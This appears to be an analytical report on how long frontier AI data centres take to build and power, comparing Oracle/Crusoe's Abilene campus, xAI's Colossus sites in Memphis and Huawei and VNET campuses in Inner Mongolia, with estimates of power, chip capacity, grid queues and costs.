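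Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimates 1 November for those two by extrapolation. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed it would take the same seven months to start running. But Epoch AI now dates Building 3's start to late May, which makes the interval eight months. By the same reasoning, mid-November is a better guess for Building 8.

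OpenAI started using the campus before all of it was finished. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said in September that OpenAI had trained the recently released GPT-6 Astra in Abilene. The release of a frontier model therefore came at most 27 months after land clearing began. The first building holds the equivalent of 127,000 H100s, compared with about 100,000 for the leading data centres of mid-2024. All eight buildings together hold the equivalent of about a million, well short of the 2.5 million that the largest training run of 2027 might use.

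### Plans and outcomes

Crusoe finished the first buildings roughly on time and the last ones several months late. Its 2024 announcement on Business Wire said the site would have power in 2025, and the trade site Data Center Dynamics later narrowed that to the first half of the year for the first two buildings. Crusoe says it met that date. But a building can have power long before all its computers are installed and working, and Epoch AI thinks Building 2 wasn't fully operational until late December.

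In March 2025 Crusoe planned to complete all eight buildings by mid-2026. Epoch AI forecast in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that the campus would pass a gigawatt in July 2026. Both dates now look about four months too early. By March 2026 the target for the full 1.2 gigawatts had moved to the end of the year, according to Converge Digest, and Crusoe will probably meet that target.

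Lancium (2025) gave the most optimistic date. Its slides from May 2025 showed 1.2 gigawatts online by the end of that year. If that meant grid power rather than working computers, Lancium missed the date by only ten weeks, because Mortenson had all five main transformers at the large substation running by 10 March 2026.

At that point the campus had far more power than it could use, since only two buildings were operational. Fitting out the others was the slow part. Crusoe finished the frame of the eighth building in November 2025, when about 7,000 people were working on the site, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. The building then needed roughly another year before it could run.

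### How Epoch AI measures build times

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Low-resolution images are available about every three days if the weather is clear, but sharper ones are sporadic. Permits and company statements provide some of the missing information.

Epoch AI estimates how much power a site can use by identifying and measuring its chillers and cooling towers. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling has to match the power. The method's main weakness is that fan speed can make the true cooling capacity as little as half or as much as double the estimate.

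In the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. When it checked against less direct evidence, such as the number of chips, its estimates were off by a factor of 1.5 or less. An error of that size could make a 0.7-gigawatt site look like a gigawatt one. Such an error matters less in Abilene, where Crusoe has disclosed the power and number of chips in each building.

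Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which also fits Abilene's first building fairly well. Crusoe completed the shell in December 2024, so operation would start by the end of May 2025. Crusoe says the first two buildings had power within a year of the start of construction, and the first racks arrived in June.

Filling a building with working chips takes longer. Building 4 had a roof by late September 2025 but probably wasn't fully operational until eight months later. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as running. Five days later, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operational, which is the capacity of only two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its estimated date for the other two to May.

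### Other large campuses

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it reported that campuses take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. Abilene, at about 2.4 years, is near the middle. But these figures were mostly forecasts, since Epoch AI expected the first sites to pass a gigawatt in 2026. The 1-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2 in Memphis. The range also leaves out projects that never reach a gigawatt, so it is a poor guide to the chance of success.

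The table compares those forecasts with the power for computers that Epoch AI now estimates at the four largest known campuses.

| Campus | Forecast date for 1 GW of total power | Power for computers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 824 MW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 MW |

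A site's total power is typically about 1.3 times the power for its computers. At that ratio, Meta's campus is at about 0.9 gigawatts, so it is probably behind the forecast too.

Stargate's five other gigawatt-scale sites started between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. In April, Epoch AI expected all of them to be complete in the fourth quarter of 2028, about three years after they began.

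Construction seems to be getting faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) tracked 138 American projects due in 2025, totalling 9 gigawatts, by satellite each week. The median build time was five months shorter than SynMax's earlier data had suggested, and very large sites were built at least as quickly as smaller ones. SynMax credits standard modular designs, closer control of suppliers and temporary structures.

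The fastest project was Meta's, which installed chips in large climate-controlled tents while the permanent building was still going up. The first structures were up eight weeks after land clearing began. Meta's 11 projects were slower than the industry average overall, so the speed probably came more from the tents than from the company. SynMax's new model counts time from the first structure, so it excludes the wait for permits or a grid connection.

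### Why electricity can take longer than the building

A large site usually needs a grid study, a transmission line with spare capacity, and a substation. Lancium had a head start on all three in Abilene.

In a grid study, engineers use simulations to check whether the grid would stay stable with the new load, including when a line or power plant fails. AI training makes this harder because thousands of chips start and pause together, so the site's demand can jump or drop suddenly. Lancium warns that swings that are harmless at 200 megawatts may be harmful at a gigawatt. Its plans for Abilene include a battery that can supply a gigawatt for four hours.

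The queue for these studies is long. By September 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, faced up to 188 gigawatts of new large loads by 2030, according to S&P Global's *Data center growth in Texas often comes with generation* (2025). The grid's record demand is 85.5 gigawatts. Many of these projects will probably never be built, but each one takes up engineers' time while it stays in the queue. Lancium told the state's utility regulator that the transmission system was "sold out", with requests outpacing approvals by over 1,300%.

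ERCOT has studied large-load connection requests one at a time, so two neighbouring projects can each look acceptable alone when the line has room for only one. In June 2026 its board backed a one-time joint study of qualifying requests, according to *ERCOT Approves Implementing New “Batch Zero Process” for Large Load Interconnections* (Wilson, Forbush and Grostefon, 2026). A joint study should produce fewer results that later prove wrong, but developers who don't qualify may have to wait for the next one.

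Abilene didn't need a long new transmission line. Mortenson had to span only 300 feet to connect the first substation. Texas had finished a network of lines in 2013 to carry wind power from the west of the state to its big cities. Michael McNamara, Lancium's chief executive, said the company chose West Texas because a line that collects power from wind farms can also deliver it to data centres.

Further growth will be harder. Lancium's plan to connect another 24 gigawatts of data centres in the Texas Panhandle requires about 1,000 miles of new lines and other upgrades, at a cost of $8.7 billion.

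In the second quarter of 2025, a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found an average wait of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, for power transformers. The wait was 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to the voltage of the grid. Mortenson had the gigawatt substation fully running less than a year after construction began by using temporary units for three of the five main transformers, which it expected to replace by October 2026. At the average wait, a transformer arriving that month would have been ordered around May 2024, before Crusoe had cleared any land.

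Suppose a developer starts with no grid approval and the study takes a year. If it orders transformers only after the approval, it will wait about three and a half years for power, even if it needs no new lines. Ordering them on the first day cuts the wait to two and a half years, but the developer may end up with transformers and nowhere to connect them. In a shortage it could probably resell them, so a rich buyer can afford the risk.

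The main alternative is to generate power on site. Crusoe ordered ten gas turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and finished a 360-megawatt plant in Abilene 13 months after work began on it, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. GE Vernova adapts these turbines from aircraft engines, and each produces only about 34 megawatts. Google's deposits in 2026 for turbines due in 2028 and 2029 suggest that buyers can wait much longer.

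The dates suggest the plant saved little time, although Cleanview thinks it let OpenAI start large training runs sooner than the grid alone would have. The gigawatt substation's first transformer was running before the plant was complete, and the other four followed within three months. Some turbines may have started earlier, since five were in place by September 2025. The plant was still useful insurance, because Crusoe couldn't have known in 2024 that the substation would go so well.

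Developers also face queues for on-site gas power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas power planned for data centres, on top of 200 gigawatts of new fossil-fuel plants for the grid. If developers build a large part of this, they will compete for the same turbines.

A gas power plant also needs a pipeline to supply it. Stargate's site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, will generate its electricity from gas using fuel cells, and problems with the gas supply could delay the site by one or two years, according to ServerNews.

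### Paying for speed

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre more than $500 million, or about $42 million a month. This looks plausible for an AI site, because analysts cited in Lancium's slides expected Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts to bring Oracle over $10 billion a year, which is more than $800 million for every 100 megawatts. Oracle would lose less than that in a year's delay, because it would save on electricity and staff. At Carnegie's rate, finishing Abilene's last two buildings four months late cost about $500 million.

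It can therefore be worth paying a lot to finish sooner. Epoch AI estimates that everything except the computing hardware costs about $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, or $1.4 billion for 100 megawatts. Paying 30% more than that $1.4 billion would add $420 million, and the developer would break even if it finished ten months sooner. Paying double would make sense only if it saved nearly three years.

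The loss is largest for a buyer whose chips have already arrived, because they age in storage. A buyer that hasn't yet chosen its chips can partly make up for the delay by buying newer ones. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* describes a second campus, next to OpenAI's, that Microsoft should be using by late 2027. Epoch AI expects newer chips to give that campus nearly 80% more computing power per megawatt. This is little help to a company in a race, since its rivals can buy the newer chips too.

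### Are half of American projects delayed or cancelled?

By April, SynMax thought that about 200 of the nearly 600 data centre projects originally due to come online in 2026 were likely to do so. Those 200 account for about 10 of the more than 30 gigawatts originally due. This is worse than the common claim that nearly half of the data centres planned in the United States have been delayed or cancelled. That claim is hard to trace to any dataset, and SynMax's estimate is the closest check on it.

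So about two thirds of the projects, and of the capacity, will probably not open in 2026. But SynMax doesn't say how many of these are cancelled, and many may open in 2027 or later. Its figures are consistent with faster construction, because developers can announce a project before they have land, power or a customer, and projects that do break ground now finish sooner than they used to.

Counting delays and cancellations together also makes it harder to tell how much capacity the country will end up with. Abilene's main campus counts as delayed, though it is only a few months late. Microsoft took over a planned 900-megawatt expansion of the campus after OpenAI pulled out, so OpenAI's withdrawal did not cancel the project (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026). Crusoe was already clearing the land when Microsoft took over, and expects the first building to have power in mid-2027 (Crusoe, 2026).

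## How xAI went from no laboratory to a frontier model

Crusoe took 16 months to get from bare land to a working building in Abilene. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in an old factory in about four months. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 with plenty of money and good access to chips, but no data centre and no model. In February 2025, 23 months later, it released Grok 3, which was about as good as the best models of the time.

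xAI built so quickly mainly because it didn't wait for the electricity grid. Keeping up with the leaders has been harder. Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and now owns the world's largest AI data centre, but Musk admitted in November that its next model would be worse than one Anthropic had already released.

### From founding to Grok 3

Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with 11 co-founders, several of whom had worked on large models at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. That November it released Grok 1, which was closer in capability to OpenAI's 2022 model GPT-3.5 than to GPT-4. xAI had no data centre yet, so it rented computing power. Musk said xAI trained Grok 2, released in August 2024, on about 24,000 H100s rented from Oracle.

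xAI's engineers had therefore been training models for about a year by the time the Memphis data centre, called Colossus, was ready. The table shows how long each step took.

| Step | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, on rented chips | March 2023 | November 2023 | 8 |
| First 100,000 chips at Colossus | May 2024 | September 2024 | 4 |
| Pre-training of Grok 3 | July 2024 | January 2025 | 5½ |
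| Further training, testing and release of Grok 3 | January 2025 | February 2025 | 1½ |
| Colossus 2, from land clearing to first cluster | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 |
| Colossus 2, from land clearing to 1 GW of total power | February 2025 | April–June 2026 | 13–15½ |

Building Colossus, pre-training Grok 3 and preparing it for release would have taken 11 months if xAI had done them one after another. They took nine and a half because xAI began training in July, when only some of the chips were installed. It was also finishing Grok 2 on Oracle's chips while it fitted out the factory.

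### What the 122 days include

On 2 September 2024, Musk said xAI had brought the first 100,000 chips online in 122 days "from start to finish", which implies a start in early May. But Fortune (2024) reported that xAI selected the Memphis site only in June, so either work began before the choice was public or Musk was counting from some earlier task.

Nvidia said training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. Musk announced the start of training on 22 July, which puts the first rack's arrival in early July. So xAI seems to have spent about two months preparing the building and two months filling it with chips.

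xAI used a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. xAI could therefore skip the stage from land clearing to a finished shell, which took Crusoe six or seven months for its first building in Abilene. According to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, builders had quoted Musk 18 to 24 months for a new data centre.

The 122 days also don't include the wait for chips. Buyers often waited many months for H100s in 2023 and early 2024, but Musk's companies already had large orders with Nvidia. Musk also had Nvidia send X and xAI thousands of chips that it had reserved for his car company, Tesla. A new customer ordering in May 2024 could have prepared a building just as fast and still had few chips to install in it.

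They also don't include a full grid connection. The factory came with 15 megawatts of power, enough for perhaps a tenth of the chips after accounting for cooling and other equipment. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, approved 150 megawatts in November 2024, two months after Musk declared the cluster online. The substation to deliver that power was running by May 2025, about a year after work on the site began.

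Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* says xAI doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in roughly 92 more days, which would put the doubling in early December 2024. Epoch AI dates it to 17 February 2025, five and a half months after the first cluster came online. The 92 days probably cover only the installation, not the months between the two phases.

### Making electricity on site

xAI filled the gap with mobile gas turbines, which arrive on trailers and can start running within weeks if there is a gas pipeline nearby. It did the same on a larger scale for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. Most of those turbines stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a defunct power plant.

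xAI didn't have to buy all the turbines itself or wait for a factory to make them. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that xAI had formed a joint venture with Solaris, a company that rents out mobile power equipment, to own 900 megawatts of turbines. Solaris also seemed to be leasing turbines from other companies to deliver sooner.

Batteries absorb sudden swings in an AI cluster's power use, which gas turbines are too slow to follow, and supply power when a turbine fails. In *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*, Canary Media counted 720 Tesla Megapack batteries in a July 2026 satellite image.

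Colossus 2 did not connect to TVA's grid until late November 2026, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid*. That was 21 months after land clearing began and 13 months after the first cluster started running. Musk says the connection will add almost a gigawatt, but Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that TVA has not confirmed that figure and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts.

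The energy data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, running just the first 239 megawatts of computers for the 13 months before the grid link arrived was worth about $3 billion.

Other developers may not be able to copy this, because xAI rented its turbines before most of its rivals tried to. Quartz (2026) cites waits of up to seven years for new gas turbines, and some data centres have turned to refurbished jet engines.

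### The dispute over the turbines

Mississippi regulators let xAI run the Southaven turbines without air permits because the state exempts portable equipment for up to a year. In April 2026 the civil rights group NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, calling the site an unpermitted power plant. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and the Memphis area had already exceeded federal air quality limits in each of the three years before 2024. In *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, Gaffney reports that neighbours also complain of a constant drone that keeps their children awake.

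The number of turbines was hard to establish. The groups that sued believed there were 33. The state then confirmed 46, Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May, and by July the state's count was 69. Together they could produce about 1,775 megawatts, as much as one of Mississippi's largest power plants.

In May the NAACP asked the court for an emergency order to shut the turbines down. xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. The US Justice Department sided with xAI in June, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. But according to The Decoder, the Environmental Protection Agency had already found that xAI was running turbines in violation of federal law. SpaceX warned investors that injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business.

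In August the company agreed to remove the 69 temporary turbines, but it will replace them with others of the same kind, according to the Russian report *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (ServerNews, 2026). SpaceX expects a dedicated gas plant to supply most of the site's power.

So xAI avoided a long wait by taking a legal risk. Some of the turbines were in place by September 2025, so a one-year exemption for them would have expired before the grid connection arrived. A court order in May 2026 could have stopped about half a gigawatt of computers. A company without Musk's political connections, or in a state with stricter regulators, might have had to wait for permits before starting.

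### How long Colossus 2 took to reach a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to 28 February 2025. The land was next to an existing building, which The Decoder says xAI bought a week later. The first cluster was running by 19 October, nearly eight months after land clearing began. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its stock market listing, says the first cluster took 91 days. That count must start in about July, when much of the preparation was already done.

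Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites a third figure, six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with around 15 months for clusters built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Satellite images from early September show that enough cooling for 200 megawatts was installed within six months, but the turbines weren't fully connected until October, so the power took almost eight months.

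Epoch AI had projected that the site would reach a gigawatt of total power in February 2026, 12 months after land clearing. On 19 January, Musk announced that it had already done so. Epoch AI's satellite analysis found only about 350 megawatts of cooling at the time, 3DTested reported, and Epoch AI moved its forecast to May.

The revised forecast was about right. Epoch AI estimates the power for computers at 490 megawatts in early April and 946 megawatts in mid-June. Multiplying by 1.3 for cooling and other equipment gives about 0.6 and 1.2 gigawatts, so the site passed a gigawatt between those dates, 13 to 15½ months after land clearing. That was one to four months later than projected, but the site took about half as long as Abilene.

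Epoch AI expects about one in five of its power estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. If the June estimate were too high by that much, the site would not yet have reached a gigawatt. However, separate calculations based on the cooling equipment, the turbines and SpaceX's plans all gave between 830 and 900 megawatts for the computers. SpaceX's filing of 1 June is better evidence against Musk's January claim, since it gives about one gigawatt of computing power for the two Memphis data centres combined.

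SpaceX now plans to add about 13 gigawatts in 2027. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, think this is possible. They have identified sites for more than nine gigawatts, of which 3.6 gigawatts are under construction. The plan will probably fall behind schedule, because Colossus 2 took more than a year to reach its first gigawatt and turbines are scarcer now.

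### What a training run adds

With the chips running, a simple formula gives the length of pre-training:

*Training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)*

Outsiders have estimated that training Grok 3 took roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation (the fraction of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice) would take about 10 million seconds, or 116 days. xAI took about four months from the day all its chips were online to the end of pre-training.

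The same run would have taken 16 months on the 24,000 chips xAI had rented for Grok 2. By then other developers would have released much better models. So xAI needed its own cluster to reach the frontier, though it could release its first models without one.

Large clusters are also hard to keep running. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Engineers have to save progress often and restart quickly, which takes experience that a new laboratory has to hire or develop.

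After pre-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, then test it and prepare it for release. xAI did this in six weeks for Grok 3. OpenAI took about seven months for GPT-4, from August 2022 to March 2023, partly because it spent longer on safety testing. A developer in a hurry can therefore save months by testing less.

The further training has become longer. xAI said that Grok 4's pre-training and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, used about the same amount of computing power. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, five months after Grok 3. Grok 5 is taking longer. SpaceX said in May 2026 that it was training the model at Colossus 2, and Musk was still describing its release as months away in November.

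### A check from Meta

Meta, which already had the chips, took a little over nine months to go from setting up a new laboratory to releasing a model near the frontier. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many users in April 2025. That June it set up the laboratory under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, and hired researchers from its rivals with enormous pay packages. The new team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It came close behind the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on general tests, but was weaker at coding.

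Meta started with data centres, hundreds of thousands of chips and many experienced engineers, so its new team could spend most of the nine months rebuilding its methods and training a model. xAI took nine and a half months from the start of work in Memphis to Grok 3, including construction, but it had already spent more than a year assembling a team and training smaller models.

Anthropic took longer than either. It was about three years old when its Claude 3 Opus model rivalled GPT-4 in March 2024. It had far less money than xAI in its early years, and less published research to learn from.

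A reasonable estimate is therefore nine months to a year for a company that has everything except the right team, and about two years for one that starts with only money and has to recruit. These estimates are based only on companies that succeeded, so a forecast for a new laboratory should also allow for the chance that it never reaches the frontier. Inflection AI, a start-up founded in 2022, raised over a billion dollars and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, but Microsoft hired away most of its staff in March 2024.

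### Why staying at the frontier is harder

Grok's position relative to the leading models has changed from month to month in 2026. xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July and presented it as close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to 钛媒体's *Grok 4.5和Claude 4.8，在我电脑里“打”起来了*, a Chinese report. In August, Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on an index of how well models use tools and complete multi-step tasks (24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026)). By mid-September, Musk considered Grok 4.7 equal to Opus 5.0 but not to the newer Opus 5.1.

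On 10 November Musk said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, but predicted that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months (International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026)). The admission is more credible than the prediction, given what Musk said about Colossus 2 in January.

Grok improved throughout this period, but so did its rivals. Grok 4.8 was due to finish training in mid-September, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Eight weeks later it still hadn't been released. Even if it had matched the world's best model when its training ended, it could have fallen behind by the time anyone used it.

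Computing power falls behind in the same way. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened. At that rate the record grows about 13-fold in 26 months, so the largest cluster of September 2024 would be less than a tenth of the size of the largest one by November 2026. To keep its place, a laboratory has to build a new, much larger cluster every year or so.

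In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent computing power at both Memphis sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and described this as a way to earn money from unused capacity. The deal covers all of what Epoch AI calls *Colossus 1*, the first data centre, which holds the equivalent of 276,000 H100s. This suggests that a lack of chips is not holding Grok back. Chinese laboratories, which are short of chips, would probably not have that much capacity to spare.

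Part of the reason may be how xAI built the site. It added whichever Nvidia chips it could get, and Tom's Hardware reports that the resulting mix was poorly suited to training Grok. Chips in a large training run have to work in sync, so slower ones delay the rest. SpaceX had also planned to train models across three linked sites, but delays in the connections and mismatched hardware caused problems, according to Asianet Newsable.

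People may matter more. At least half of xAI's 12 founders, the recruits who had made its fast start possible, had left by February 2026. SpaceX may also have rented out chips simply because it needed the money, since its AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, and Grok might be better if xAI had kept them all. Either party can end the rental agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could have that computing power back in three months.

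## Data centres in Inner Mongolia, where chips are the constraint

Inner Mongolia, a cool region of northern China, has cheap land and plenty of power, but chips are harder to get there than buildings. In Memphis, xAI had chips and had to hurry to find electricity. Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, took 34 months to reach the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. xAI's Colossus 2 had more than three times that capacity within eight months of land clearing.

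The dated records from Inner Mongolia don't show that China builds data centres much faster than the United States, at least once construction has begun, although American executives often say it does.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Crews began clearing land in three zones on 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a date for each building that probably holds AI chips. The table shows running totals for power and computing capacity, and the power figures cover only the computers.

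| Building | Starts operating | Months since land clearing | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 20 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | 31 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | 34 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| 2 | December 2026 (estimate) | 38 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| 6 | February 2028 (estimate) | 52 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of what Colossus 2 had in June. Colossus 2 has since grown by about a third, which would lower the share to between 5 and 6%, but Building 2 should bring the share back to about 7%. Horinger's projected capacity for early 2028 is less than 8% of what Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have in early 2027.

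### How Epoch AI counts chips it can't see

Epoch AI started with the cooling equipment, as it did in Abilene. The buildings in Horinger's three zones look nearly identical from above, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. AI servers need much more cooling than ordinary servers, so Epoch AI concluded that the North zone probably doesn't hold many AI servers. The four finished buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for computers drawing 286 megawatts.

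Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what seems to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured ghost images because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. These signs indicate that three of the four buildings are running. For Building 2, Epoch AI relied on a local government notice from September that the building had passed a completion step, and allowed three more months to install the servers.

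No image shows how many racks are full or which chips are in them. Epoch AI assumed that 76% of the racks were in use, the reported figure for the whole Horinger New Area, which includes other data centres. It therefore counted four buildings with cooling for 286 megawatts as 216 megawatts. If the three running buildings were full, they would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

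Epoch AI guessed the type of chip from its estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start work four months after Huawei sells them. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so around 11% of them would have gone to Horinger. That share is plausible for Huawei's flagship campus, but it shows only that the estimate isn't impossibly high.

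Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 13% of Colossus 2's capacity in June. The 7% figure could therefore easily be off by a factor of two, but Colossus 2 almost certainly has several times the capacity.

Epoch AI could also have missed a bigger Chinese campus. Cottier and Bye searched the main data centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They are Huawei's campus in Wuhu, in eastern China, and a site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia.

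### VNET's campus in Ulanqab

The data centre company VNET began clearing land for its Ulanqab campus in March 2024. Its first building was running by July 2025 and its fourth by December, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The four buildings have computing power equivalent to about 108,000 H100 chips, and 221 megawatts of power capacity for computers. Epoch AI thinks the chips may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but calls this speculative.

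Epoch AI projects 341,000 H100-equivalents and 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027. That date may be too early, since Epoch says in its notes that it expects the nine buildings to be fully running in late 2027 or early 2028.

The projection also seems to assume that VNET can fill the new buildings with 910Cs. VNET would need about 307,000 more, roughly 70% of the 910Cs Huawei is expected to make in 2026, and the supply of foreign memory for those chips is running out. If VNET had to use Huawei's newer 950DT chips in the same buildings, the campus would reach only about 240,000 H100-equivalents, because the 950DT does less computing per megawatt.

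### Computing capacity per megawatt

Dividing each site's H100-equivalents by the power for its computers gives:

| Site | Chips | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (June 2026) | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,175 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 489 |
| Horinger | Mostly Ascend 910C | 476 |
| Horinger, Building 6 (projected) | Ascend 950DT | 274 |

Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing power per megawatt as Horinger. Building 6 would widen the gap, because each 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100 and needs nearly 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. H100-equivalents measure raw speed, so they may understate the 950DT's value for work that depends more on memory.

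The next table shows what a million H100-equivalents would need at these rates. It adds 30% for cooling and other equipment and assumes the site uses 70% of its capacity on average, the middle of Epoch AI's range. The building costs come from ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, which estimates that building a 400-megawatt data centre costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States, excluding hardware.

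| For a million H100-equivalents | Nvidia chips in America | Ascend 910C in China | Ascend 950DT in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computers | 0.85 GW | 2.1 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Total power | 1.1 GW | 2.7 GW | 4.7 GW |
| Electricity per year | 7 TWh | 17 TWh | 29 TWh |
| Construction | $8.5 billion | $12.6 billion | $22 billion |

Chinese builders charge 40% less per megawatt, but a developer using 910Cs would still pay about one and a half times as much for buildings. Chinese electricity would have to be about 60% cheaper for the power bills to match. At an assumed six cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra ten terawatt-hours a year would cost $600 million.

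Those sums are small compared with the price of the chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, costs about $8 million, so the 1.3 million 910Cs needed for a million H100-equivalents would cost about $27 billion. A rich company or a government could afford the extra buildings and electricity, but it would have more trouble getting that many chips.

Epoch AI's estimates of total capital cost come to roughly $38 million per megawatt at Horinger, Colossus 2 and VNET's site, probably because Epoch AI applied a standard rate. If so, the difference in cost per H100-equivalent, about $79,000 at Horinger and $32,000 at Colossus 2, only reflects the difference in computing power per megawatt and is no evidence about Chinese prices.

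*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's huge expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the AI gap. Cheap and plentiful power lets Chinese companies use inefficient chips that an American developer, waiting years for a grid connection, would not want. But power can't make up for chips that Huawei doesn't have the memory to build, so chip supply remains the main obstacle for now.

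### DeepSeek's gigawatt site

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, reportedly plans a site of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab. It could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The reports come from unnamed sources, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them. But it was advertising data centre jobs in the city by April 2026, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). If the opening date holds, the site's first computers will start working at least a year and a half after those advertisements.

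DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for the site, according to TechNode (2026), and plans to use them to run its models rather than train them. Together they would have the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, close to what Horinger has now. At the power per chip that Epoch AI expects in Horinger's Building 6, they would need about 370 megawatts, including cooling.

Filling the whole gigawatt would take about 430,000 of these chips. Outlook Business reports that a shortage of advanced memory could limit Huawei's output of 950DTs to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, and that DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to deliver. At 160,000 chips a year, DeepSeek would need 2.7 years to fill the site, and would then have about a fifth of the computing capacity that Colossus 2 had in June 2026. Huawei's output should grow, so the wait may be shorter, but the chips could still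 arrive well after the building is ready.

This makes the size of a Chinese site a poor guide to its computing capacity. By July 2026 the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and switched on part of it (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). Z.ai was running several clusters of 10,000 chips each. If these chips use as much power as those at Horinger, each cluster needs about 20 megawatts, including cooling, so about 50 clusters would use a gigawatt.

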